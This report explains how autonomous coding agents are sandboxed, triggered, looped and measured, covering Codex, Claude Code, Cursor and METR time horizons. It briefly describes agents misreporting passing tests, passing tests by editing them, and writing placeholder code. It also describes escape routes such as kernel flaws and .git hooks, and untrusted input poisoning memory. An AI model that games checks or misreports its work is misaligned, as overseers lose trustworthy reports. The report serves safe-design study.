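But the same researchers found that the tests helped little. They gave agents 200 bugs to fix, sometimes allowing unlimited testing and sometimes forbidding tests and removing the software they needed. For Claude Code and Codex, the ban lowered the success rate by an average of only 1.25 percentage points, which could be due to chance. It also cut Claude Code's token use by more than half. The two agents finished between 54% and 66% of cases with a single edit, so there was often nothing for a test to correct.

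Passing the agent's own tests was also weak evidence that a fix was right. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the agent's own checks before failing the official ones. An agent that misunderstands a bug may well choose tests that reflect the same misunderstanding. These were fairly contained bugs in established Python projects, and the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer current. Early tests are probably more useful on a day-long job where each step builds on the last, but passing them still doesn't prove that the work is correct.

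### What a sandbox enforces

An agent with a shell can look in places nobody anticipated. When Yang and colleagues tested coding agents on known bugs, they first deleted each project's history, because an agent could have found the real fix there with one command. On an ordinary laptop, a program can usually read, change or delete whatever its user can, including family photos and saved passwords.

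Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* says that in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restrictions. A sandbox avoids both options because the operating system blocks actions outside a fixed boundary, and the agent works inside it without asking for approval.

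OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in settings for Codex:

| Setting | Changing files | Network access for commands |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | None | Off |
| Workspace | Project folder and temporary folders | Off unless the user enables it |
| Full access | No sandbox limits | No sandbox limits |

Codex recommends the workspace setting for folders under version control, where users can reverse changes, and read-only for other folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If a command needs more access than the sandbox allows, Codex asks the user for approval or, if the user has chosen one, an automatic reviewer. Users can also turn off approval requests and keep the sandbox, in which case the agent must work within the sandbox's limits or stop.

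Some folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including .git, which holds the project's history, and .codex, which holds the agent's settings. The .git folder can also contain scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of the project, so an agent that could write there could leave behind code that later ran outside the sandbox. The default limits mainly restrict writing, so an agent may still be able to read sensitive files elsewhere on the computer. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains how to make particular files unreadable.

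Turning on network access lets Codex's commands connect anywhere, unless the user also turns on a proxy, a program that all the traffic has to pass through. The proxy allows only listed sites, and a rule blocking a site overrides any rule allowing it. By default, it also blocks addresses on the local network, which keeps the agent away from internal company systems. For web searches, Codex normally uses OpenAI's stored index of results, so it can look things up without connecting to a live page.

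OpenAI's own staff work under similar rules. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a configuration that allows the company's own sites and a Microsoft login page, blocks the public text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar sites. Administrators set these limits, and employees can't override them.

The operating system can restrict what a program does because the program cannot open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, OpenAI's Codex starts each command with bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program a restricted view of the file system, and uses seccomp to block selected system calls. An earlier version used seccomp to cut off the network (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). Macs have a built-in equivalent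 called Seatbelt. On Windows, OpenAI prefers to combine special low-privilege user accounts, file permissions and firewall rules.

The kernel enforces these limits however the model writes its code. It blocks both "rm", the Linux command for deleting files, and a Python script that deletes the same files in another way. A harness that only searched commands for "rm" would miss the script. Every program that a command starts inherits the limits, so an agent can't escape them by having a test start a script that starts another shell.

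**Containers and virtual machines.** Codex can also run on OpenAI's computers, where each task gets a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Containers on the same machine share its kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can let a program escape. A small virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds another barrier but also some overhead. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex mode that leaves isolation entirely to an outer layer, such as a Docker container or a Firecracker virtual machine. In this mode, Codex adds no protection of its own, even if the outer layer is badly configured.

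**Snapshots.** Isolation also makes it easier to start again. For their experiments, Yang and colleagues placed each project in a read-only layer and directed all changes to a second layer on top. The agent could edit anything in the project, and deleting the upper layer restored the original without a new download. Anthropic uses saved states to let an agent wait for something and then continue. It stores a container's state after about five minutes of inactivity and can restore it for up to 30 days.

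### Keeping credentials out of reach

A sandbox confines the code that runs inside it, but a password stolen from it works from any computer. The safest design therefore keeps passwords and access keys out of the sandbox.

In the cloud, Codex splits each task into two phases. During setup, scripts can use the network and any secrets the developer has configured, for example to download a private software library. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work with the network off by default. The agent can use the library but never has the secret used to download it. But a test that needs a live password will fail, so the agent can't check that part of its work.

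Another method leaves the key with a separate program. In Anthropic's system, when Claude's code calls a tool such as issue_refund, the code pauses and the shop's software makes the payment. The payment key never enters the container, so even hostile code that fully controlled the container could not copy it and use it elsewhere. The hostile code could still request refunds for as long as it ran, so the shop's software also has to check the amount and the customer.

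A container does little to protect secrets stored inside it. OpenAI warns that when Codex has full access within a developer's container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including the user's Codex login, and recommends this setup only for trusted projects. Tool results can also be dangerous. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that when models call tools through code, the results can pass directly into programs that run, bypassing checks designed for ordinary function calls.

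### More useful, more dangerous

An agent can use write access to files to fix a bug, network access to install a missing library, and database credentials to correct a customer's record. The same permissions also let it wipe out a week's work, send the company's code to a stranger, or corrupt every customer's record. The sandbox can't block the harmful uses while allowing the useful ones, because both rely on the same permissions.

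The danger also depends on how permissions combine. An agent that can both read confidential files and access the internet can publish those files with a single bad command, while an agent with only one of these permissions can't. Rules limiting which sites an agent can visit reduce this risk but don't remove it. An agent allowed to download a library from GitHub may also be able to upload private code there, because the rule doesn't restrict what the agent does on the site.

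OpenAI now relies more on the sandbox's boundary and less on asking users about individual commands. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI retired a Codex setting that asked before every command that could change something, even when the sandbox already restricted that command. That seems reasonable for harmless commands, since a user who sees dozens of requests an hour will stop reading them, but it also makes mistakes in the boundary matter more.

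Exceptions are the easiest way to get a sandbox's boundary wrong. Users can let commands that begin with certain words run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends narrow rules, such as one for "cargo test", which tests programs written in the language Rust, and warns against broad ones such as "python". A rule for "python" would permit any Python program, and so almost any action. Even the narrow rule permits more than it seems to, because "cargo test" runs whatever code the test files contain, and a coding agent can normally edit those files.

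## What keeps an agent working when nobody is at the keyboard?

An agent with a shell and a sandbox can do a lot of work by itself, but it normally stops once the model replies without requesting a tool. A person then reads the reply and types the next request. To keep going overnight or for a week, an agent needs five more things:

- **Trigger:** a schedule, event or message that starts a run without anyone typing a prompt.
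- **Loop:** software that prompts the model again when it stops.
- **Memory:** files and other records that outlast the context window.
- **A machine that stays on:** a harness can't run on a sleeping laptop.
- **Stopping rule:** a condition that ends the work.

None of these needs a special model, and one programmer can assemble all five from ordinary software.

### Eight repositories and a Mac mini

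Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a system that has looked after eight code repositories since the summer. It runs on a Mac mini with no screen. Five times a day, starting at 01:05, the computer's scheduler launches a script that loads the necessary credentials, checks usage meters and starts Claude Code with a long file of instructions. This first session, the orchestrator, hands out the work in a fixed order:

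1. Repair any repository whose main version fails its automatic checks.
2. Repair open pull requests that fail theirs.
3. Respond to Holloran's review comments.
4. Work through open issues (written requests for fixes or features), most urgent first.
5. Turn follow-up ideas from earlier pull requests into new issues.

The fifth step means that the system writes part of its own to-do list.

For each job, the orchestrator starts a worker, a second agent with a short brief and a fresh copy of the repository. The worker writes the code, runs the checks and sends its changes to a separate Claude process for review. The worker fixes whatever the reviewer finds and resubmits until the reviewer replies "No issues found". The reviewer receives only the changes, not the worker's reasoning, because, according to Holloran, a model reviewing its own work in the same context mostly agrees with itself.

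Only Holloran can merge the results. The workers use their own GitHub account, which can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them, so the restriction holds even if a model ignores its instructions. Holloran gets a review request only after every check has passed. When a job depends on a decision that Holloran must make, the orchestrator adds a question to a numbered list in a file instead of guessing. Each pull request also lists the reviewer's findings that the worker chose to skip, with reasons, and Holloran reads that list first.

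One run in November opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. If "a few" means three, that averages about five and a half minutes each, which is plenty for a routine library update but not much for a new feature. Holloran gives no total for the five months and doesn't say how many merged changes later proved faulty, so the account is better evidence of how much such a system can produce than of the quality of its work.

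Most of the trouble came from the surrounding software. Logins failed without an error message, and runs ended with a success code when something had gone wrong. Workers reported passing tests when the official checks failed. Once the repositories were private, the checks used up a month's allowance of running time in 11 days. Holloran also admits misjudging how far to trust strangers' comments on pull requests, and found access keys leaking into transcripts. Holloran advises anyone building something similar to start with the surrounding software and the human approvals, because the prompts are the easy part.

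### What starts a run

Holloran's trigger is a clock, but commercial products also let events start a run. Anthropic launched one such product as Routines on 14 April 2026 and now calls it cloud scheduled tasks, according to *Claude Code Routines*, a page on a personal website. A user saves a prompt, chooses the repositories and outside services Claude may use, and attaches one or more triggers. A task can run on a schedule, at most once an hour. It can also start when something happens on GitHub, such as a new pull request, or when another program sends a request to the task's own web address.

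Suppose the online shop's monitoring software detects a burst of checkout errors at 3 a.m. and sends an alert to that address. Claude starts a new session, compares the errors with recent changes to the code and opens a draft pull request with a proposed fix. The engineer on duty starts by reviewing a possible fix instead of looking for the cause.

The code editor Cursor has a similar feature with a longer list of triggers. According to Cursor's *Automations*, a run can start when an error-tracking service records a new fault, or when someone posts in a Slack channel or reacts to a message with a particular emoji.

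When an agent runs on a schedule, its owner decides when it runs and what it is told, but an event trigger lets other people influence both. A stranger who can open a pull request on a public project could start an agent there and supply some of the text it reads. Cursor refuses most runs on pull requests from forks, the copies of a project that outsiders work in, because running outsiders' code with the project's permissions isn't safe. Anthropic labels the text that arrives through a task's web address as untrusted data and tells Claude to ignore any instructions in it unless the saved prompt says otherwise.

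Anthropic also gives the saved prompt less authority than a live message. Claude carries it out as an assignment but can't treat it as approval for actions during the run. That seems right, because someone who wrote "keep the dependencies up to date" in June has not agreed to whatever that involves in December.

A trigger can also fail to fire without anyone noticing. GitHub events above an hourly limit are dropped. If a user's connection to GitHub expires, Anthropic skips the runs, and after 72 hours it turns the task off. Even a run marked "Succeeded" may have done nothing useful, because the label means only that the session ended without a reported failure. The user has to open the transcript to learn whether Claude did the work.

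Scheduled runs usually start with an empty context, but some continue an existing conversation. OpenAI's *Automations* describes "thread automations", which run Codex in the same conversation every few minutes, daily or weekly. They suit jobs such as watching a slow command until it finishes or checking whether a reviewer has replied. OpenAI advises users to state in the prompt what Codex should report and when it should stop.

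Whether an agent can keep working unattended depends partly on where it runs. According to Anthropic, a task that Claude's desktop app runs locally starts only while the app is open and the computer is awake. Codex's project automations likewise need the app to be running and the project to be on disk. Closing the laptop in the evening therefore keeps both from running overnight. Cloud tasks avoid this, but they work on a copy of the code and reach everything else through accounts that the user has connected.

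### From a one-line script to /goal

A trigger starts a run, but the model may still stop halfway through a large job and report on its progress. The crudest remedy is to start it again, forever. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley did this in 2025 with a single line for the command shell, published in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*:

```bash
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

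Huntley's technique is a one-line loop that passes a file of instructions to Claude Code, waits for the agent to finish and then repeats. He named it after a hapless child in *The Simpsons* and used it to build a new programming language called CURSED.

Every pass begins with the same instructions and an empty context. The agent reads the specifications and a list of unfinished work, picks the most important item, builds it and tests it. If the tests pass, it updates the list and commits the code, which saves a version that anyone can return to later. The next pass starts with a shorter list. Huntley insists on one item per pass, because results get worse as the context window fills.

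Ralph needed a lot of correction. The agent would search the code for an existing feature, miss it and build it again. It also wrote placeholder code that compiled but did little. Huntley added an instruction in capital letters forbidding placeholders, but warns that Ralph may ignore it early on, and suggests running more loops to find and replace them. One specification defined the same keyword in two conflicting ways, and Huntley noticed only after a month, by which time Ralph had wasted many passes on it. Huntley also tells readers that they will sometimes wake up to code that doesn't compile and have to decide whether to rescue it or return to an earlier version.

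Huntley claims that Ralph can replace most outsourced programming on brand-new projects, but the evidence is anecdotal. Huntley mentions an engineer who earned an exceptional return by using Ralph on a contract, and links to a report from a hackathon where a coding agent in a loop produced six code repositories overnight. Huntley's own example, CURSED, was still unfinished, and Huntley expected it to have significant gaps. Although the loop could run unattended, Huntley got results partly by watching the agent's output as it worked and looking for bad habits to correct.

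The technique went viral anyway in the last weeks of 2025, according to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026). The piece also discusses a version from Anthropic that used a "stop hook", a check the harness runs whenever the model tries to finish. Unlike Huntley's script, a stop hook can send the model back to work in the same session, with its transcript intact.

In 2026 both big coding agents made this a standard command. OpenAI added /goal to Codex at the end of April, and *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) described it as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. Anthropic added a command of the same name to Claude Code about two weeks later.

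In Claude Code, the user types a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass", and Claude starts working towards it. According to Anthropic, each time Claude finishes a turn, the harness sends the condition and the transcript to a second, smaller model. That model returns one of three verdicts, with a short reason:

- **Not yet met:** Claude starts another turn and takes the reason as guidance.
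- **Met:** the goal ends.
- **Impossible:** the goal ends, and the harness records a failure.

The second model has no tools, so it can't open a file or run a test and judges only what appears in the transcript. If Claude writes that the tests pass but hasn't run them, the second model has nothing to check that claim against. Anthropic therefore recommends conditions that specify the evidence required, such as "npm test exits 0", meaning that the test command finishes without reporting a failure. It also suggests stating anything that must not change. An agent told only to make the tests pass could do so by editing them, and a clause such as "no other test file is modified" rules out some of those shortcuts.

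In the version that OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes, Codex itself, rather than a separate judge, decides whether it has met its goal. When a turn ends with the goal unmet, the harness adds a prompt that restates the objective and requires Codex to compare it with concrete evidence, such as test results or changed files, before declaring success. In OpenAI's example, the goal is for a checkout page to respond to 95% of requests in under 120 milliseconds, with every correctness test still passing. A drop from 180 to 135 milliseconds is progress but doesn't meet the goal, so Codex continues. The goal is also unmet if the time falls below 120 milliseconds but a test fails.

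Each design has a weakness. Codex can rerun the benchmark before it answers, but it is judging its own work, which Holloran avoids. Claude Code's evaluator is separate from the model doing the work, but it can't check anything outside the transcript. When a script can test the result, it is better than either design, and Claude Code users can set up a stop hook that runs one after every turn.

Setting a goal does not change an agent's permissions. In Manual mode, Claude Code still asks before actions that the user's settings don't already allow, so an agent left with a goal overnight may stop at the first prompt. Anthropic describes auto mode and /goal as complementary, since auto mode removes the prompts for individual tools and /goal removes the prompts between turns. If a trigger also supplies the initial prompt, the agent can work from start to finish with nobody present.

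### When to stop

Huntley's script has no stopping rule. In it, "while :" means "repeat forever", so the loop runs until someone kills it or the account reaches a limit. By then the agent has sometimes finished its list or started on work that isn't on it. Dex calls the result of leaving the loop on too long "overbaking".

A goal works as a stopping rule only if the agent can reach it. OpenAI gives the example of a finance paper on hedging that it asked Codex to reproduce. The paper did not include the random seeds, training data or saved models behind its results, so Codex could not replay the original experiment. A goal of "reproduce the paper" would have left Codex to run indefinitely or claim too much. OpenAI instead asked for the strongest reproduction that the available materials allowed, with a report separating confirmed results from approximations and claims it could not check. Codex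 rebuilt the pricing calculations, trained replacement models and ended with a partial reproduction.

Limits on time and money can stop an agent when its goal doesn't. When a token budget set in Codex runs out, Codex is supposed to stop substantive work and summarise what remains, and the harness records the goal as limited by budget rather than complete. The model can mark a goal complete, but it can't lift the budget. In Claude Code, a user can write "or stop after 20 turns" into the condition. This limit is softer because Claude reports its progress against the clause and the evaluator judges whether it has been reached. A cap that the harness enforces by counting the turns itself doesn't depend on either model.

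Agents can also get stuck without stopping. If Claude answers the evaluator several times in a row without using a tool, Claude Code ends the loop and returns control to the user. Codex suppresses the next automatic turn after just one without a tool call. When a background command has delayed a Claude Code goal for 30 minutes, the harness prompts Claude to check on the command, then waits an hour before the next check and two hours before each later one. If nobody is using the session, it wakes Claude at most three times. Earlier versions had no limit, so a hung command could have kept waking Claude and using up tokens all weekend.

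Some errors also stop the run. An expired login or an empty account clears a Claude Code goal, since only a person can fix those. After a dropped connection or an overloaded server, the harness retries up to three times and then pauses, so a brief fault at 1 a.m. can stop work until the owner returns in the morning.

### Memory that outlasts the context window

Ralph keeps its memory in ordinary files. The specifications describe the finished product, fix_plan.md lists what is missing, and AGENT.md records how to build and run the program. Git, the standard version-control system, holds every saved version of the code. Huntley also tells the agent to explain in each test why the test matters, because a later pass will not have the reasoning behind it. Without that note, an agent that sees a test fail has little basis for deciding whether to repair the code or delete the test.

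These files need maintenance. Huntley threw out the to-do list several times when it had drifted from the project, and ran a pass that compared the code with the specifications to write a new one. Holloran's orchestrator writes a note whenever something breaks in an interesting way, recording the cause and how to apply the lesson. After five months there were 98 notes, some correcting earlier ones. Two rules the agent had "learned" about unreliable checks turned out to be false.

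A mistake in a transcript usually disappears with the session, but once saved to memory it affects every later run until someone finds it. Cursor's automations can keep notes between runs by default, and the company warns that untrusted input may lead to misleading or malicious notes. Users can read and edit them, which is a good reason to keep an agent's memory in plain text.

### What a long run costs

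Resending the transcript at every turn makes long runs expensive. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 400,000 on the 200th. The total input is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2,000 × 20,100 = 40.2 million tokens.

At an assumed price of $8 per million input tokens, that comes to about $322. The cost grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so a 400-turn run would cost almost four times as much, about $1,283.

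Caching removes most of this cost. The model company stores a processed version of text the model has already read, and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. Only 400,000 of the 40.2 million tokens are new, and they cost $3.20. If cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens, the other 39.8 million cost $7.96, for a total of about $11. The model's output is extra, and some companies also charge for writing to the cache.

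Companies keep cached text for only a limited time, though, so turns cost more when they are far apart. If an agent returns to a 400,000-token conversation after the cache has expired, rereading it costs $3.20 at these prices, even if the agent finds nothing to do. Five such wake-ups a day would cost $16.

Caching also doesn't keep the transcript from filling the context window. Huntley had about 170,000 tokens to work with, and this transcript would exceed that on turn 86. The usual solution is compaction, in which the harness replaces older material with a summary. Codex can do this repeatedly, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*, so the size of the window no longer limits the length of a run.

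Suppose the harness compacts the transcript whenever it reaches 100,000 tokens, replacing it with a 10,000-token summary. Over 200 turns it does this four times. Alternatively, it could follow Huntley and start a new session every ten turns, with 10,000 tokens of plans and specifications each time. With the same prices and the same 2,000 tokens per turn, the input costs are:

| Method | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
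|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole transcript | 40.2 million | $322 | $11.20 |
| Compact at 100,000 tokens | 10.9 million | $87 | $5.60 |
| Start again every ten turns | 4.2 million | $34 | $5.50 |

Compaction saves $235 without caching but less than $6 with it, so with caching, the main reason to compact is to fit the context window and keep the model's attention on the current task.

Compaction loses detail. If a user writes "don't touch the payments folder" on turn 3, the instruction survives only if the model includes it in each successive summary. The Dev Interrupted podcast episode *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop* discusses Huntley's preference for avoiding compaction altogether. Starting each pass from the same files requires some repeated reading but guarantees that the model receives the specifications word for word. In any long run, an instruction that must hold throughout belongs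 in a file that the harness loads every time, or better still, in a permission that the model can't change.

### What still waits for a person

The main coding products combine these parts in different ways.

| Product | What starts it | Where it runs | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code scheduled tasks | Schedule, GitHub event or web request | Anthropic's cloud, or an organisation's own machines | Actions that the owner's rules reserve, and runs with repeated blocks |
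| Cursor Automations | Schedule or events in many services | Cursor's cloud, or a team's own machines | Pull request approval, unless the team lets an agent give it |
| Codex goals | A user's command | The user's computer or OpenAI's cloud | Whatever the user's approval settings require |
| Codex automations | Schedule | The user's computer, for project tasks | Nothing during the run by default; results go to an inbox |
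| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | An assignment or a mention in a comment | The cloud | Approval of its draft pull request |

Claude's rules on human approval have changed quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* said that runs would have no approval prompts. By November, cloud runs normally began in auto mode and could stop for a person, for example when the automatic reviewer had blocked too many actions. The prompt then waits in the session until somebody opens it, which can leave a task stuck overnight.

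Codex automations, by contrast, never ask for approval unless an administrator has forbidden running without it. An action outside the sandbox fails, and Codex has to finish without it or report the problem. The run won't hang, but its success and safety depend on the sandbox settings. A task that edits files fails in read-only mode, and OpenAI warns of elevated risk with full access.

Anthropic has also changed the limits on where scheduled runs can save work. In June, they could by default push code only to branches (separate lines of changes within a repository) whose names began with "claude/". By November, Claude still used such branches unless the prompt directed it elsewhere, but Anthropic told users who wanted a firm limit to set it in GitHub. GitHub applies those rules to the account the user connected, so the agent can bypass any rule that the user can.

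The agent also acts under its owner's name. Code and Slack messages from a Claude scheduled task appear as the user's own. By default, the task can use and write to every service the user has connected, though the user can remove some. Holloran's bot account is safer, and it lets colleagues see who did the work. Similarly, a team administrator in Cursor can give each automation its own service account, and its pull requests then appear under Cursor's name instead of a colleague's.

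GitHub's coding agent, which Sacra's *Cursor's Shift to Autonomous Agents* calls the closest big-company equivalent to Cursor's automations, leaves more to people. Developers can start it from GitHub, Slack, the project tracker Jira and several other places, but it delivers a draft. Cursor and GitHub now both let an agent give an approval that used to come from a colleague. In Cursor's case, this applies to changes that its agent rates as low-risk.

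### Agents that stay on

All of these products still begin with a task that someone has defined. OpenAI has tested a "Persistent mode" for Codex that would let it create some of its own tasks. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) summarises Wired's report of 27 August 2026 on the mode, which followed the appearance of references to it in Codex's public code. Codex would keep working until the user put it to sleep, and would create follow-up tasks across sessions using earlier conversations and information about the user.

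The long-running mode described in Infobae's *OpenAI prepara una IA capaz de trabajar durante horas o días* (2026) is more modest than the headlines suggested. It appeared among the settings for how much computing effort Codex puts into a task. A related setting, "proactivity", would let Codex review finished work, check whether a change had the intended effect and suggest next steps. Under the draft instructions, Codex was to message users sparingly, stay close to its existing task and not start entirely new work without authorisation. OpenAI confirmed the experiment but had no plans to launch it soon.

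Even in this form, persistent mode would have the agent look for another task after finishing one, whereas with /goal the agent stops when it meets a definition of "finished" that the user set in advance. A persistent agent's work would instead be limited by its permissions, its budget and its own judgement of what counts as closely related work.

Personal assistants already work more like this, and they handle more than programming. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps, runs periodically to check whether anything needs attention. It uses the same heartbeat as a Codex thread automation, but it may have access to its owner's email and calendar instead of a single code project. That access also makes it attractive to attackers. As a safeguard, OpenAI's Dots can read but not change anything when they act on their own initiative.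 An assistant with this restriction can notice overnight that a flight has been cancelled and find an alternative, but it can't book the new seat until its owner agrees.

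## How much do agents do on their own, and how well?

Reports about what agents do on their own often mix up how difficult a task they can finish, how long they run before stopping, and how much freedom their users give them. An agent might take 20 minutes to make a repair that would take a programmer five hours, and its user might approve every command or none.

### How hard a task can an agent finish?

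METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures difficulty with the time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined this as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on two collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter ones. They then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

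p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where h is the time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour on the older tasks. Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than threefold growth a year.

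The 27 hours are human working time, and the agent may run for much less. They also come with a 50% failure rate. If the owner of the online shop gave an agent a 27-hour job every evening, about half the mornings would begin with a failed job, and the owner would still have to work out which half. For more dependable results, the owner would have to choose much shorter jobs. With k = 0.86, a value assumed here for illustration, the curve gives:

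| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last row is very sensitive to the assumed curve, but the drop between the 50% and 80% success rates is real. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's own published 80% figures are far more modest. Running a job several times can help, since three independent attempts at a task with a 50% success rate have an 87.5% chance of producing at least one success. But attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason, and the owner needs a reliable way to recognise a successful one.

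The time horizon is also uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so few were left that the best models could not complete.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the times humans took on the tasks, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. We therefore know the rate of improvement much better than the current level. However,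 the reanalysis could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would affect the rate too.

Witkin mainly objects that the original tasks were unrealistic. A computer could score all of them, none involved working with other agents, and few required careful use of a limited resource or penalised a single mistake, which matters much more when an agent emails customers.

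METR's November update added some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How often do agents succeed at real work?

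OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports how often coding agents succeed at tasks given to them by the company's researchers. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. Agents working alone completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

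Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from the same report, including 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

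A curve like METR's, drawn through the two October results, crosses 50% success at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. An estimate from two points is crude, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets 16 minutes for 80% success at OpenAI. He uses more detailed data, adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The figure for Google is about nine minutes. Naam calculates that forecasts based on METR's measure are 33 times too long for OpenAI's real work, and argues that the gap is growing.

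Some of this gap comes from how METR sets its human completion times. It bases them on generally skilled programmers, who can take up to ten times as long as an expert who already knows the project. OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own code, so a job they consider an hour's work might count as several hours on METR's scale. Naam accepts this but points out it can't explain a factor of 33. Vague instructions and faulty tools, both normal in real jobs, probably account for some of the rest.

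METR's time horizon is good evidence that models are improving fast on well-specified work, but it is a poor guide to how long a job you can leave an agent to do unsupervised.

### How long do agents run before they stop?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on how long agents run. It measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

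The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

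The rise was smooth. If better models alone had caused it, it should have jumped at each new model release. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work.

These figures come only from interactive sessions, in which a person types the requests. They leave out scheduled jobs and overnight loops, so they almost certainly understate the longest runs. They also can't be compared directly with time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take people. At the time, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. That estimate doesn't measure how long the model itself would take, and a faster model can have a longer time horizon and shorter turns.

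Anthropic has since published data on about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026. It reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. That figure measures how much people use the tool, and much of the time may be short turns with a person watching.

### How much freedom do users give them?

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, according to the February study. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

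Users who approve each command have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one, but users who have turned off approvals have to step in while the agent is working. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The experienced users were therefore still supervising, at least while they were at the keyboard. Anthropic acknowledges that they might also have interrupted more often because they gave Claude harder tasks. The data are from before Anthropic made the automatic reviewer the default on several plans, so the share of sessions without manual approval is probably much higher now.

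Claude also stops to ask questions, which limits how much it does on its own. On the most complex tasks, it stopped more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval for an action. This safeguard doesn't work in an overnight run, when nobody is there to answer.

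Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' own agents. Claude classified the calls from the surrounding text and found some human involvement in 87% of those for the simplest goals, but only 67% for the most complex. Human involvement was least common in the work where mistakes are hardest to spot. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

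The study concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Data from Anthropic's own staff offer some support: between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the other main evidence is METR's time horizon, which is measured on tidy tasks with no real consequences. Users' caution looks reasonable, since OpenAI's agents still fail most research tasks that take four to eight hours.

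### What does a day of agent work amount to?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) measures agents' total running time across an organisation. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every human workday. Agents therefore ran for about 25 hours for each eight-hour day a person worked. Before June, agents' total running time had been lower than the total hours people worked.

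OpenAI added up the running time of most of its coding agents. It counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and people who build infrastructure. The total doesn't reflect whether an agent succeeded, so one that fixes a bug in ten minutes adds less than one that fails after three hours.

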